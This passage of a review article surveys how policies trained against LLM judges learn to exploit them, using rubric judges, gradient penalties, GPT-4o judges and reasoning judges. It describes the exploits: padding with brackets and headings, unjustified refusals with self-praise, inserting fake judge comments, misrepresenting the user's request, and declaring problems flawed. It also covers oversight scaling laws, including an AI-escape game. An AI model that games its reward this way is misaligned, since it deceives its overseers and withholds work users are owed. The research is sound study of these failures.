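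A stronger judge helped here. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even a perfect judge can't take points off for a fault that no criterion mentions.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for the comparison without a rubric. Under those instructions, the models had to score conciseness separately and rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't train a policy on rubrics that put more weight on avoiding errors, so their explanation rests on correlations. The rising HealthBench score in the same run doesn't settle the matter either, because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight is for including content.

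### A small judge with a steadier policy

A developer can also change how the policy learns and keep the small judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the judge's score, where a small change in an answer, such as an extra bracket, changes the score a lot. They therefore penalize steepness. If J is the average reward and ∇J is the direction in which changing the policy's weights raises it fastest, training maximizes

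J − γ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they compute the gradient, shift the weights slightly along it, compute it again and compare the two. Unlike a KL penalty, this method doesn't hold the policy close to its starting point.

The experiment used school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the right answer and scored each reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the trained policies' accuracy on new problems. The smaller policy began at 3.0% and the larger at 37.5%.

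| Policy and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5B policy, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B policy, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5B policy, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy ended up almost unable to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies exploit the judge by filling their answers with brackets and invented markup. The gradient grew as the exploitation began, so a growing gradient could serve as a warning.

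They then trained the 0.5B policy against two stronger judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The stronger judges helped, but the 1.5B judge with the gradient penalty produced a policy about as accurate as a stronger judge did without it. Training times were also similar, at 84 minutes for the 1.5B judge with the penalty and 88 minutes for the 4B judge without it.

These judges differed in more than size. The 4B model came from a later family, and Ackermann and colleagues gave it a different reply format because the model worked better with that format. Test accuracy also doesn't measure how deeply the policy had fooled each judge. The method's designers acknowledge that if a judge gives high scores to a broad, flat region of bad answers, a penalty on steepness could steer the policy towards that region.

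### GPT-4o as judge in two experiments

Two accounts of training against GPT-4o seem to contradict each other. The first, *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), began with a small judge. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and an untrained copy of the same model judged the solutions without seeing a correct answer. The policy learned to exploit the judge under three of the four prompts tested, but with the most explicit prompt the judge's reward stayed in line with a program's verdicts. The judge was the same size each time, so the prompt alone determined whether the policy learned to exploit it.

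Simonds and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge another 7B policy on integration problems from a student competition at MIT. The policy's score rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o could solve only 42% of the problems itself. They report that GPT-4o resisted exploitation better than the small judges and was less sensitive to the wording of its prompt.

The evidence for that claim is thin. The paper reports no error rates for GPT-4o, and the small judge had failed on a different task. On simple integration problems, the same small judge wrongly accepted about 10% of bad solutions, a share that slowly grew, but the policy trained against it still improved. The researchers also ended the GPT-4o run early because of its cost, while the policy was still improving, so they would not have seen a later collapse.

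The second account, Jinyan Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), describes such a collapse. It reports on 16 training runs that combined four policies with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA. GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each answer with a reference, and it also graded the policy on SimpleQA, a set of questions that the policy never trained on.

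For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked around 5% of the policy's SimpleQA answers as correct. Within a few hundred more steps, that share rose to about 95% on the training curves. But GPT-4o marked only 31.3% of answers as correct on a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, and Jinyan Su doesn't explain the discrepancy. Either way, the policy had not learned the facts, since only 6.7% of its answers in that sample contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training.

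The policy had started to write long answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections. GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent, as it accepted between 32% and 34% of the same answers each of the five times it marked them. Jinyan Su then asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to the original model's answers without changing their content, and the share that GPT-4o marked as correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that GPT-4o is generally more likely to accept neatly formatted answers. Some of the rise could come from correct facts that GPT-4o added while rewriting, since there is no count of how many rewritten answers contained the reference answer.

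The two accounts are compatible. In the integration experiment, the judge saw only the final answer, usually a formula, which left little room for headings, whereas on HotpotQA it marked free text. The policy also mattered. GPT-4o's marks on HotpotQA were the only reward in four of the 16 runs, and only one of those four policies exploited them. Together, the experiments show that a frontier model can resist exploitation for hundreds of steps and still fail badly, but nobody has shown how often this happens.

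Jinyan Su later switched to a judge with a five-line prompt in place of a long set of rules and examples, and saw no more exploitation. The post calls this judge "much smaller", referring to the length of its prompt. Only one run in 16 had gone wrong before the change, so the clean runs afterward are weak evidence that the shorter prompt stopped the exploitation.

### Why parameter counts mislead

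The audit by Lyu and colleagues found no tendency for larger judges to accept fewer empty answers. The table lists six of their judges from smallest to largest, with the share of 471 maths problems on which each accepted two kinds of empty answer.

| Judge | Lone symbol | Empty reasoning opener |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
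| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |

The smallest judge is one of the two most resistant, while the largest, at 35B, accepts the lone symbol more often than any other judge in the table. A policy that wrote the symbol in 4% of its answers would earn nearly 9 rewards a step from the 35B judge, far above the level at which policies in these experiments began to exploit their judges. However, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that this judge would resist exploitation throughout a 300-step run with a policy that had seen the symbol in only 0.3% of its fine-tuning examples.

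The 35B and 27B models come from the same developer and received the same prompt, but they differ in more than size because the 27B model belongs to a later release. The "A3B" in the 35B model's name means that only about 3 billion of its parameters are active for any one token. The 27B model's name has no such label, which suggests that it uses all 27 billion. If so, the 35B model would use less computation per token and be the smaller judge by that measure.

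Newer models aren't always more resistant either. The 35B model is newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and almost never accepts the empty opener, but it accepts the lone symbol more often. A newer model may have fewer flaws and still have one serious enough to ruin a run.

A judge's model family can matter more than its size. Mahmoud and colleagues tested several models before choosing their two judges, and recorded how often each one marked a medical criterion as met when the panel did not. gpt-oss-120b made this error on 4.8% of all criteria, and gpt-oss-20b, a model from the same family with a sixth of the parameters, made it on 5.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is larger than gpt-oss-20b, made it on 37.1%. The small gap within the gpt-oss family suggests that size was not the main reason gpt-oss-120b outlasted GPT-4o-mini. gpt-oss-120b is also about a year newer and can reason at length before it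 answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did not do a training run with gpt-oss-20b as judge, which would have helped to separate these causes.

In one of the cleanest size comparisons among text judges, the larger judge was easier to exploit. Zhao and colleagues tested two prompted Qwen2.5 judges from the same release, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger one accepted about five times as many empty answers. In maths, that order reversed when the prompt left out the question. Which size is safer can therefore depend on the prompt, even within the same family and release.

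A judge's error rate on answers that the policy actually writes is therefore a better guide for a developer choosing between two judges than its parameter count. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train the same policy against judges of several sizes from one model family, all with the same training and prompt. Among text judges, Liu, Yu and colleagues came closest, with fine-tuned judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that scored without reasoning.

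## Judges that reason before they score

A developer can give a judge more computation without making it larger by having it reason before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the same policies against judges with and without reasoning, all of which had learned from the same gold-standard judge. The policies trained against reasoning judges scored much higher with the gold-standard judge. But when the researchers read the answers of one of the best-scoring policies, they found that it had learned to fool the gold-standard judge too.

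### Checking an answer or following it

A judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring can redo a calculation, go through the user's requests one by one, or notice that a promised proof is missing, which a judge that scores immediately has no room to do. *Think-RM* (2025) makes the usual case for reasoning judges, which is that scalar reward models often overfit to patterns in their training data, while judges that explain themselves draw on their base model's existing knowledge and so cope better with scarce data and unfamiliar answers. That would be an advantage during training.

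However, as Huang and colleagues suspected, the policy's answer can steer the judge's reasoning. Zhou (2026) measured this effect in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B solved school maths problems, judged its own solutions without a reference, and then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. The answer format left little room for working, which kept the model's accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

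Zhou then varied the judge's instructions. When told to solve the problem again and compare, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, even though the policy's answer was still visible. The comparison used a fixed set of only 128 problems, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

A short argument explains the difference. If a judge settles on its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Therefore

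FPR ≤ share of those problems that the judge gets wrong

If this judge had solved the problems independently when asked to recheck them, its false positive rate would have been at most about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so its reasoning must have relied heavily on the answer it was supposed to check.

When the commit-first verdict was used as the reward, the false positive rate stayed at zero throughout training. This method works only when the answer is short enough to match exactly. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer for the judge to commit to, so it has to reason about the text it is given.

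### Fixed tests with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared untuned Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with thinking switched on and off. Each judge picked the better of two answers from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. These are the accuracies of the 4B model, including a version that got a written rubric in place of thinking:

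| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, with rubric | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

On average, thinking added 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt added only 4.5 points and used about eight times as much. The exception was safety, where a rubric helped the two larger models more than thinking did. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because the rubrics spelled out what a proper refusal looks like and when refusing is wrong.

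They also tested whether irrelevant changes would alter the 4B model's verdicts. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that most people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming a supposed author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Mentioning a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
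| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking raised average consistency from 85.3% to 91.1%, but lowered it from 85.7% to 83.7% on difficult chat questions with a supposed author.

These results are encouraging because padding and claims of popularity resemble ways that policies exploit judges. But the researchers wrote each distraction once and never revised it, while a policy in training generates thousands of variations and gets a reward for the ones that work. Even with thinking on, padding changed about one verdict in six, which is often enough for a policy to learn to use it.

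Reasoning also seems to help only when the judge is large enough. With thinking on, the 0.6B judge scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety questions, which is worse than guessing. *Think Twice* (2025) reports a similar pattern for specially trained judges. On its benchmarks, reasoning judges with more than 14B parameters beat scalar reward models, but a 7B one trailed even weak scalar models.

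### Matched judges, trained by one gold standard

None of those tests involved training a policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues did train one, following the design of Gao and colleagues, with a large model in place of human raters. This gold standard, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort, scored answers to a broad mix of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained judges built from Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores.

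The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion, because larger ones would have cost too much to train and run. After imitating the gold standard's reasoning and scores, they went through reinforcement learning, in which a judge that gave a score of ŝ where the gold standard gave s earned

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A score that was off by 3 points therefore earned 0.89, and a reply without a valid score earned −1. This stage mostly fixed the format of the replies. It reduced the share of malformed replies, such as those where the judge repeated itself without stopping, from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

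The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They trained the policies on about 117,000 prompts that were new to the judges, and used the gold standard to score the policies' answers to another 1,000. In a preliminary experiment, policies had written answers designed to trick the judge, so the researchers added a rule to the judging prompt that any such answer should count as very poor.

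All the fine-tuned judges were trained on the same gold-standard scores, so any disagreement with the gold standard is an error rather than a difference in preference. The same is true of Gao and colleagues' reward models.

On ordinary answers, reasoning clearly helped the untuned models, except the 1.7B one, which often skipped reasoning even when it was turned on. After fine-tuning, most of the difference between judges with and without reasoning disappeared. The 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

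### Without reasoning, larger judges only lasted longer

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge was exploiting it badly by the end of the run. Most of these policies reached the maximum reward of 9 from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Gao and colleagues saw the same overoptimization with scalar reward models.

Larger judges generally held out longer, and their policies reached a higher peak before declining, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the collapse.

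A KL penalty didn't prevent exploitation either. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the 14B judge with four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and saw similar exploitation each time. They tried this with only one judge and one policy, but Gao and colleagues had reached the same conclusion.

### Rising scores for worthless answers

Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also reached nearly the highest possible reward, but this time the gold standard's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Taken at face value, this means that training against a 4B judge with reasoning improved the policy by the gold standard's measure, which training against a 14B judge without reasoning had failed to do.

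Liu, Yu and colleagues read about a hundred answers that the Llama policy wrote after 1,100 training steps against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests without good reason, praised itself for refusing, and added other text meant to sway the judge. When a user asked for an essay about habits that make people successful, the policy refused, and gpt-oss-120b gave it 9 out of 9. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepted the policy's grounds for refusing and concluded that the answer contained no attempt at manipulation.

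This is the weakness that Zhou measured in maths, here in a much larger model. gpt-oss-120b had plenty of room in its reasoning to check whether the request was forbidden, but it relied on the answer's claims instead. OpenAI had trained it to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads. The researchers also rewrote its prompt several times, adding rules against this trick, but the model still missed it.

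The answers fooled a judge that had played no part in the training, too. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which another language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. These are the scores of the Llama policy beside those of some well-known models:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
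| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

In creative writing, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to avoid doing the tasks it was given scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1. It did less well on the hard prompts, which are mostly about software and mathematics, but still scored far above a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

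The exploit may not be equally common in all three policies. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies also gained under the gold standard, but they did less well on Arena-Hard. Liu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the starting model explains the difference. The answers they describe come from Llama policies, so it is unclear how much of the Qwen policies' gain was real.

### What made the reasoning judges different

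Writing out reasons was not enough to produce this result. The researchers changed one feature of the judges at a time and trained policies against each version. The table leaves out the number of thinking tokens where the paper gives no average.

| Judge | Thinking tokens | Agreement with gold standard | Gold standard's scores for its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0 | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
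| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0 | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | 982 | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 8B, shorter reasoning | 200 | 86.0 | lower on average than with 982 |
| 8B, shortest reasoning | 43 | 79.9 | worse exploitation than with 200 |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | – | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | – | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | – | 85.1 | rose, then fell |

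The 14B judge with rubrics had the closest agreement, but policies trained with it learned to exploit it, while those trained with the 4B reasoning judge kept improving. Agreement on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of a judge's resistance to exploitation, as benchmark accuracy was for scalar reward models.

Two judges skipped imitation, the stage in which they would have learned to copy the gold standard's reasoning. They learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the gold standard's scores. Policies exploited both of them much as they exploited judges that don't reason. Skipping imitation had lowered the 4B judge's agreement by less than one point, so imitation hardly affected how it scored ordinary answers. It did change how the judge responded to the unusual answers that a policy writes late in training.

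The imitating judges had much more to learn from than scores alone would have given them. A score from 0 to 9 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about gpt-oss-120b's judgment of an answer. A thousand tokens of its reasoning can show which rules it applied, what it checked and what it accepted without checking. At a thousand tokens each, 164,000 examples contain roughly 160 million tokens of reasoning.

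Policies still exploited a judge without reasoning when it was given rubrics. gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14B judge received these rubrics both during its own training and when scoring the policies. Rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the untuned 14B model, but only by about two points for the fine-tuned one. Each rubric was written before there was any answer, so it could only cover faults predicted in advance, and earlier experiments with rubrics show that such lists leave out many faults.

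This experiment didn't include a reasoning judge with a rubric. That would have been worth trying, because the Llama policy's exploit was a bogus refusal, and Jayarao and colleagues found that rubrics helped more than thinking on refusals. But attempts to fix gpt-oss-120b's prompt failed, which is a reason not to expect too much from adding a rubric.

**Length of reasoning.** The researchers trained 8B judges to copy the shorter reasoning that gpt-oss-120b produced at medium and low effort. They kept only the examples in which it reached the same score as at high effort, so all three judges learned from the same verdicts. Longer reasoning gave more protection against exploitation. Policies trained against the 43-token judge reached high rewards sooner and exploited it more severely than those trained against the 200-token judge. The 200-token judge produced better policies, especially from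 Qwen2.5, but on average they were worse than those from the 982-token judge.

The judge with the shortest reasoning also had less training data (125,000 examples compared with 164,000) and agreed less with the gold standard to begin with. These differences may explain some of its weakness.

Policies trained with the 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak and declined less than those trained with the 1.7B judge without reasoning, but they still declined. A reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters was too small to get the protection seen in the larger reasoning judges.

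Qwen3-4B made a poor judge when it was prompted to reason and score without fine-tuning. The policies trained against it soon earned higher rewards from it, but their gold-standard scores improved only slightly. The policies may have been exploiting the judge, or its scoring may have differed from the gold standard's from the start, since it had never been trained on the gold standard's scores. In either case, it did much worse than the fine-tuned version of the same model.

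The researchers also trained 8B judges to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The reasoning judge chose correctly 94.8% of the time, and the non-reasoning judge 90.0%. The Llama policy exploited the non-reasoning judge when trained against it, but did very well under the gold standard when trained against the reasoning judge. It again did so by writing for the judge, adding praise for its own answers and misrepresenting what the user had asked for. GPT-4.1 tended to grade the answers by the misrepresented request. With a statistical correction for style, this policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the correction, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model listed. Training against comparisons takes so much compute that the researchers tried only one size of judge and one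 policy.

These controls don't separate the effects of two differences between the successful judges and the 14B judge. The successful judges wrote out reasoning before scoring, and they had also been trained on the gold standard's reasoning. No judge without reasoning had access to the gold standard's reasoning, except in diluted form through rubrics. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also trains policies against answer-only and thinking judges, but it compares two complete training recipes and states that it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning format.

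### How much the extra computation matters

Training a policy against a reasoning judge takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to generate reasoning about every answer the policy produces. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours per run, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours per run. They also had to train the judge beforehand. Each hundred steps of its reinforcement learning took 32 GPUs about 20 hours, and the best versions needed 100 to 200 steps.

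A rough calculation suggests that extra computation doesn't explain why the reasoning judges did better. Computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so one unit here is 1,000 tokens processed by a 1B model. If the prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, a 14B judge that replies with only a score uses about 14 units. A 4B judge that also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning processes 2,000 tokens and uses about 8 units, while an 8B judge that does the same uses about 16.

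On these assumptions, the 4B reasoning judge needed less computation than the 14B judge, and the policies trained against it lasted longer as measured by the gold standard. In practice the reasoning judge would still be slower, because a model processes a prompt all at once but generates its reasoning one token at a time. A developer with enough computing power to run a 14B judge can probably run a 4B reasoning judge, if the delay is acceptable.

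### Longer resistance or a shared blind spot

These results could mean that reasoning judges resist exploitation longer, so a policy improves for longer before it starts to exploit the judge. They could also mean that policies do exploit reasoning judges, but later and in ways the gold standard also fails to detect, so the exploitation is scored as improvement.

The second reading is right for the end of training, at least with the Llama policy. A policy that refuses to write a requested essay and praises itself has not become more helpful, whatever score gpt-oss-120b gives it. Nearly every answer in the sample that the researchers read was of this kind. If people had scored the answers, exploitation would have plateaued close to 100%.

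It is less certain what happened before step 700. The gold standard's scores were rising slowly, so the policy may have been giving honest answers that were getting better, in which case exploitation began very late. But that date is based on the shape of the score curve. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, a rare exploit that was slowly spreading would produce the same shape, with a long quiet period followed by a sudden takeover. The example that Liu, Yu and colleagues print comes from step 1,100, and they give no count of unjustified refusals during the run. Counting refusals in saved answers would settle the date with little work.

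Most of the controls are consistent both with longer resistance and with judges sharing the gold standard's blind spots. Imitating the gold standard's reasoning might teach a judge to check answers properly, or to miss the same errors. A judge trained without imitation has its own weaknesses, which the gold standard can detect, so a policy trained against it scores lower with the gold standard. Longer reasoning could mean more careful checks or closer imitation, and a 1.7B judge could be too small for either.

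Some of the evidence favours real resistance. Policies trained against judges without reasoning settled on answers that gpt-oss-120b rated as bad. Policies trained against the larger reasoning judges didn't adopt those exploits, most likely because the judges gave them low scores. With the 1.7B judges, the gold-standard score fell as the policies got worse, and the reasoning judge still had the higher peak. Reasoning learned from a strong model therefore seems to prevent the exploits that the strong model can detect. A policy can still find exploits that the strong model misses, as the Llama policy did when given a thousand steps.

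Imitation probably isn't the only source of common blind spots. GPT-4.1 learned nothing from these experiments, and the Llama policy fooled it as well. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may have weaknesses in common for that reason, but Zhou found the same thing across developers. After the policy had trained on Qwen3-4B's verdicts, judges that had played no part in its training accepted more of its wrong answers than before:

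| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

A panel of the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers when all three had to agree. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). The judges therefore shared some mistakes, but the main problem was that each one accepted so many wrong answers.

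Zhou could see all this because the gold standard was an exact match with known solutions, which persuasion can't affect. To find out how long reasoning judges resist exploitation, researchers would have to repeat the experiment of Liu, Yu and colleagues with people reading answers from every stage of training, or on tasks with checkable results. Copying one model's reasoning and using an unrelated model as the gold standard would also help, but less, because these exploits transfer so well.

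The results with an independent check so far come from small judges. Lyu and colleagues used a rule as their gold standard and found that policies exploited both of their 1.5-billion-parameter judges built on a reasoning model. Reasoning therefore doesn't rule out exploitation, but we can't tell whether it delayed exploitation because those judges had no matching versions without reasoning.

Until there is better evidence, developers need to be careful about relying on a stronger model's scores to detect cheating. When a policy is trained with a judge that doesn't reason, the scores the stronger model gives it fall as it starts to cheat, which warns the developer. But if the judge has learned to reason like the stronger model, those scores can rise sharply just as the policy stops doing its job.

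## Whether the gap between judge and policy sets the speed

A policy improves during training, while its judge usually stays the same. Developers also keep replacing their policies with more capable ones, so a judge that has long resisted exploitation may soon have to score a stronger model. One account, the gap account, is that a policy exploits its judge sooner when the judge has a smaller lead over it, so developers must improve the judge whenever they improve the policy. Another, the judge account, is that the timing depends on the judge's own quality, so a good judge should last about as long against a strong policy as against a weak one.

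### Why changing only the judge can't decide

Let J be the judge's ability and P the policy's, on some common scale, and suppose that

ln(onset) = a + bJ − cP

If the gap between judge and policy sets the speed, b and c are equal and positive, so only the difference J − P matters. If the judge alone sets it, b is positive and c is zero.

Most comparisons of judges train one policy against several judges, which can measure b but not c. A stronger judge also has a larger lead over the same policy, so both accounts predict that it will last longer. For example, policies exploited GPT-4o-mini more than gpt-oss-120b. This could be because GPT-4o-mini is a weaker judge or because its lead over the policy was smaller.

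A crossed design trains several policies against several judges, so that some pairs have similar gaps but different judges. Suppose two policies have abilities of 1 and 2, and two judges have abilities of 3 and 4. Pairing the weaker policy with the weaker judge and the stronger policy with the stronger judge gives a gap of 2 in both cases. The gap account predicts the same onset for both pairs, while the judge account predicts a later onset with the stronger judge. A comparison in which the weaker judge has the larger gap is an even better test, because the two accounts then make opposite predictions.

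### Abler policies and flawed rewards

The idea that more capable policies are better at exploiting their reward is older than language-model judges. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward formulas for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to Covid, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They varied the policy's parameter count by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger policies earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

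One formula rewarded a high average speed on a highway that cars were joining from a ramp. Small policies let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left the passengers in those cars stuck.

These results suggest that c is above zero, since the reward stayed the same and only the policy changed. However, Pan and colleagues mostly compared finished policies of different sizes, which shows how much damage each one did but not how soon. More capable policies also didn't always do harm. In the Atari game, under a formula that rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger policies generally survived longer and scored more points.

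Evidence from language models is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that true quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, however, larger policies peaked and declined earlier against the same reasoning judge.

### Errors that are harder to catch

A more capable policy might fool a judge sooner because its mistakes look more like correct work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification*, without training any models. Fifteen models answered questions in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each judged answers from all 15. The judges reasoned before giving a verdict and saw no reference answer.

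As the models writing the answers got stronger, the judges caught far fewer of their wrong answers and accepted slightly more of their right ones. Question difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges caught, so the drop can't simply be because strong models fail only on hard questions.

The judge's own ability also mattered, but how much depended on the difficulty of the questions. On medium-difficulty questions, models judged answers better roughly in proportion to how well they could solve the questions themselves. On easy questions, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B.

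This gives the gap account a plausible mechanism, because an abler policy would start training with a higher false-positive rate. But a policy's ability also works in the other direction. Zhou points out that the share of answers a judge accepts can exceed the share that are right by at most

1 − accuracy

A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by up to 80 percentage points if the policy is right 20% of the time, but by only 10 if it stays right 90% of the time. The difference reached 74 points in Zhou's experiment, where the policy trained on its own model's verdicts. A more capable policy may therefore write more convincing errors, but it makes fewer of them for the judge to accept.

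### A formula for overseeing stronger models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer the most explicit model of how a gap in ability affects oversight. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and a usually stronger opponent who tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400))

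With equal ratings the guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins once in 11 games, or about 9%.

A rating in one game isn't the same as general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating stays flat until the model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. They measure general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. On the rising part of both lines, the difference in game ratings is

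constant + m₁ × (guard's ability) − m₂ × (opponent's ability)

where m₁ and m₂ are the slopes of the two lines. This has the same form as the equation for onset, with m₁ in place of b and m₂ in place of c. The gap in general ability therefore decides the result only when the two slopes are equal, and in the four games that Engels and colleagues tested they were not.

In a debate game, the judge's rating rose with its ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. The judge account predicts this pattern, but Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because the debaters argue against each other. In a war game in which an AI tries to escape, the guard's ability also mattered much more than its opponent's.

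The result was nearly the reverse in a game where one model hides a flaw in a program and another, the guard, looks for it. The hider's rating rose steeply, while the guard's hardly rose at all. Even there, more capable hiders were just more likely to produce a hidden flaw that worked, and were no better at avoiding detection.

Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight of an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability succeeds 9.4% of the time in the war game, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where guessing would give 50%. These estimates include help from models of intermediate ability. But all the players were prompted models that never trained against the guard, so the estimates can't be converted into training steps. Engels and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the settings where others should test the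 framework next.

### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy using a weaker model as the judge. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make weaker judges the norm. They write that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy.

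The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, trained on problems like those in school mathematics competitions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. It read each problem and solution without a reference answer and voted eight times. The reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour. An answer checker served as the gold standard.

The judge solved 66.7% of new problems when it attempted them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. A policy trained on the answer checker's verdicts instead of the judge's reached 77.3%.

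The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues measure exploitation by the fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

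MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

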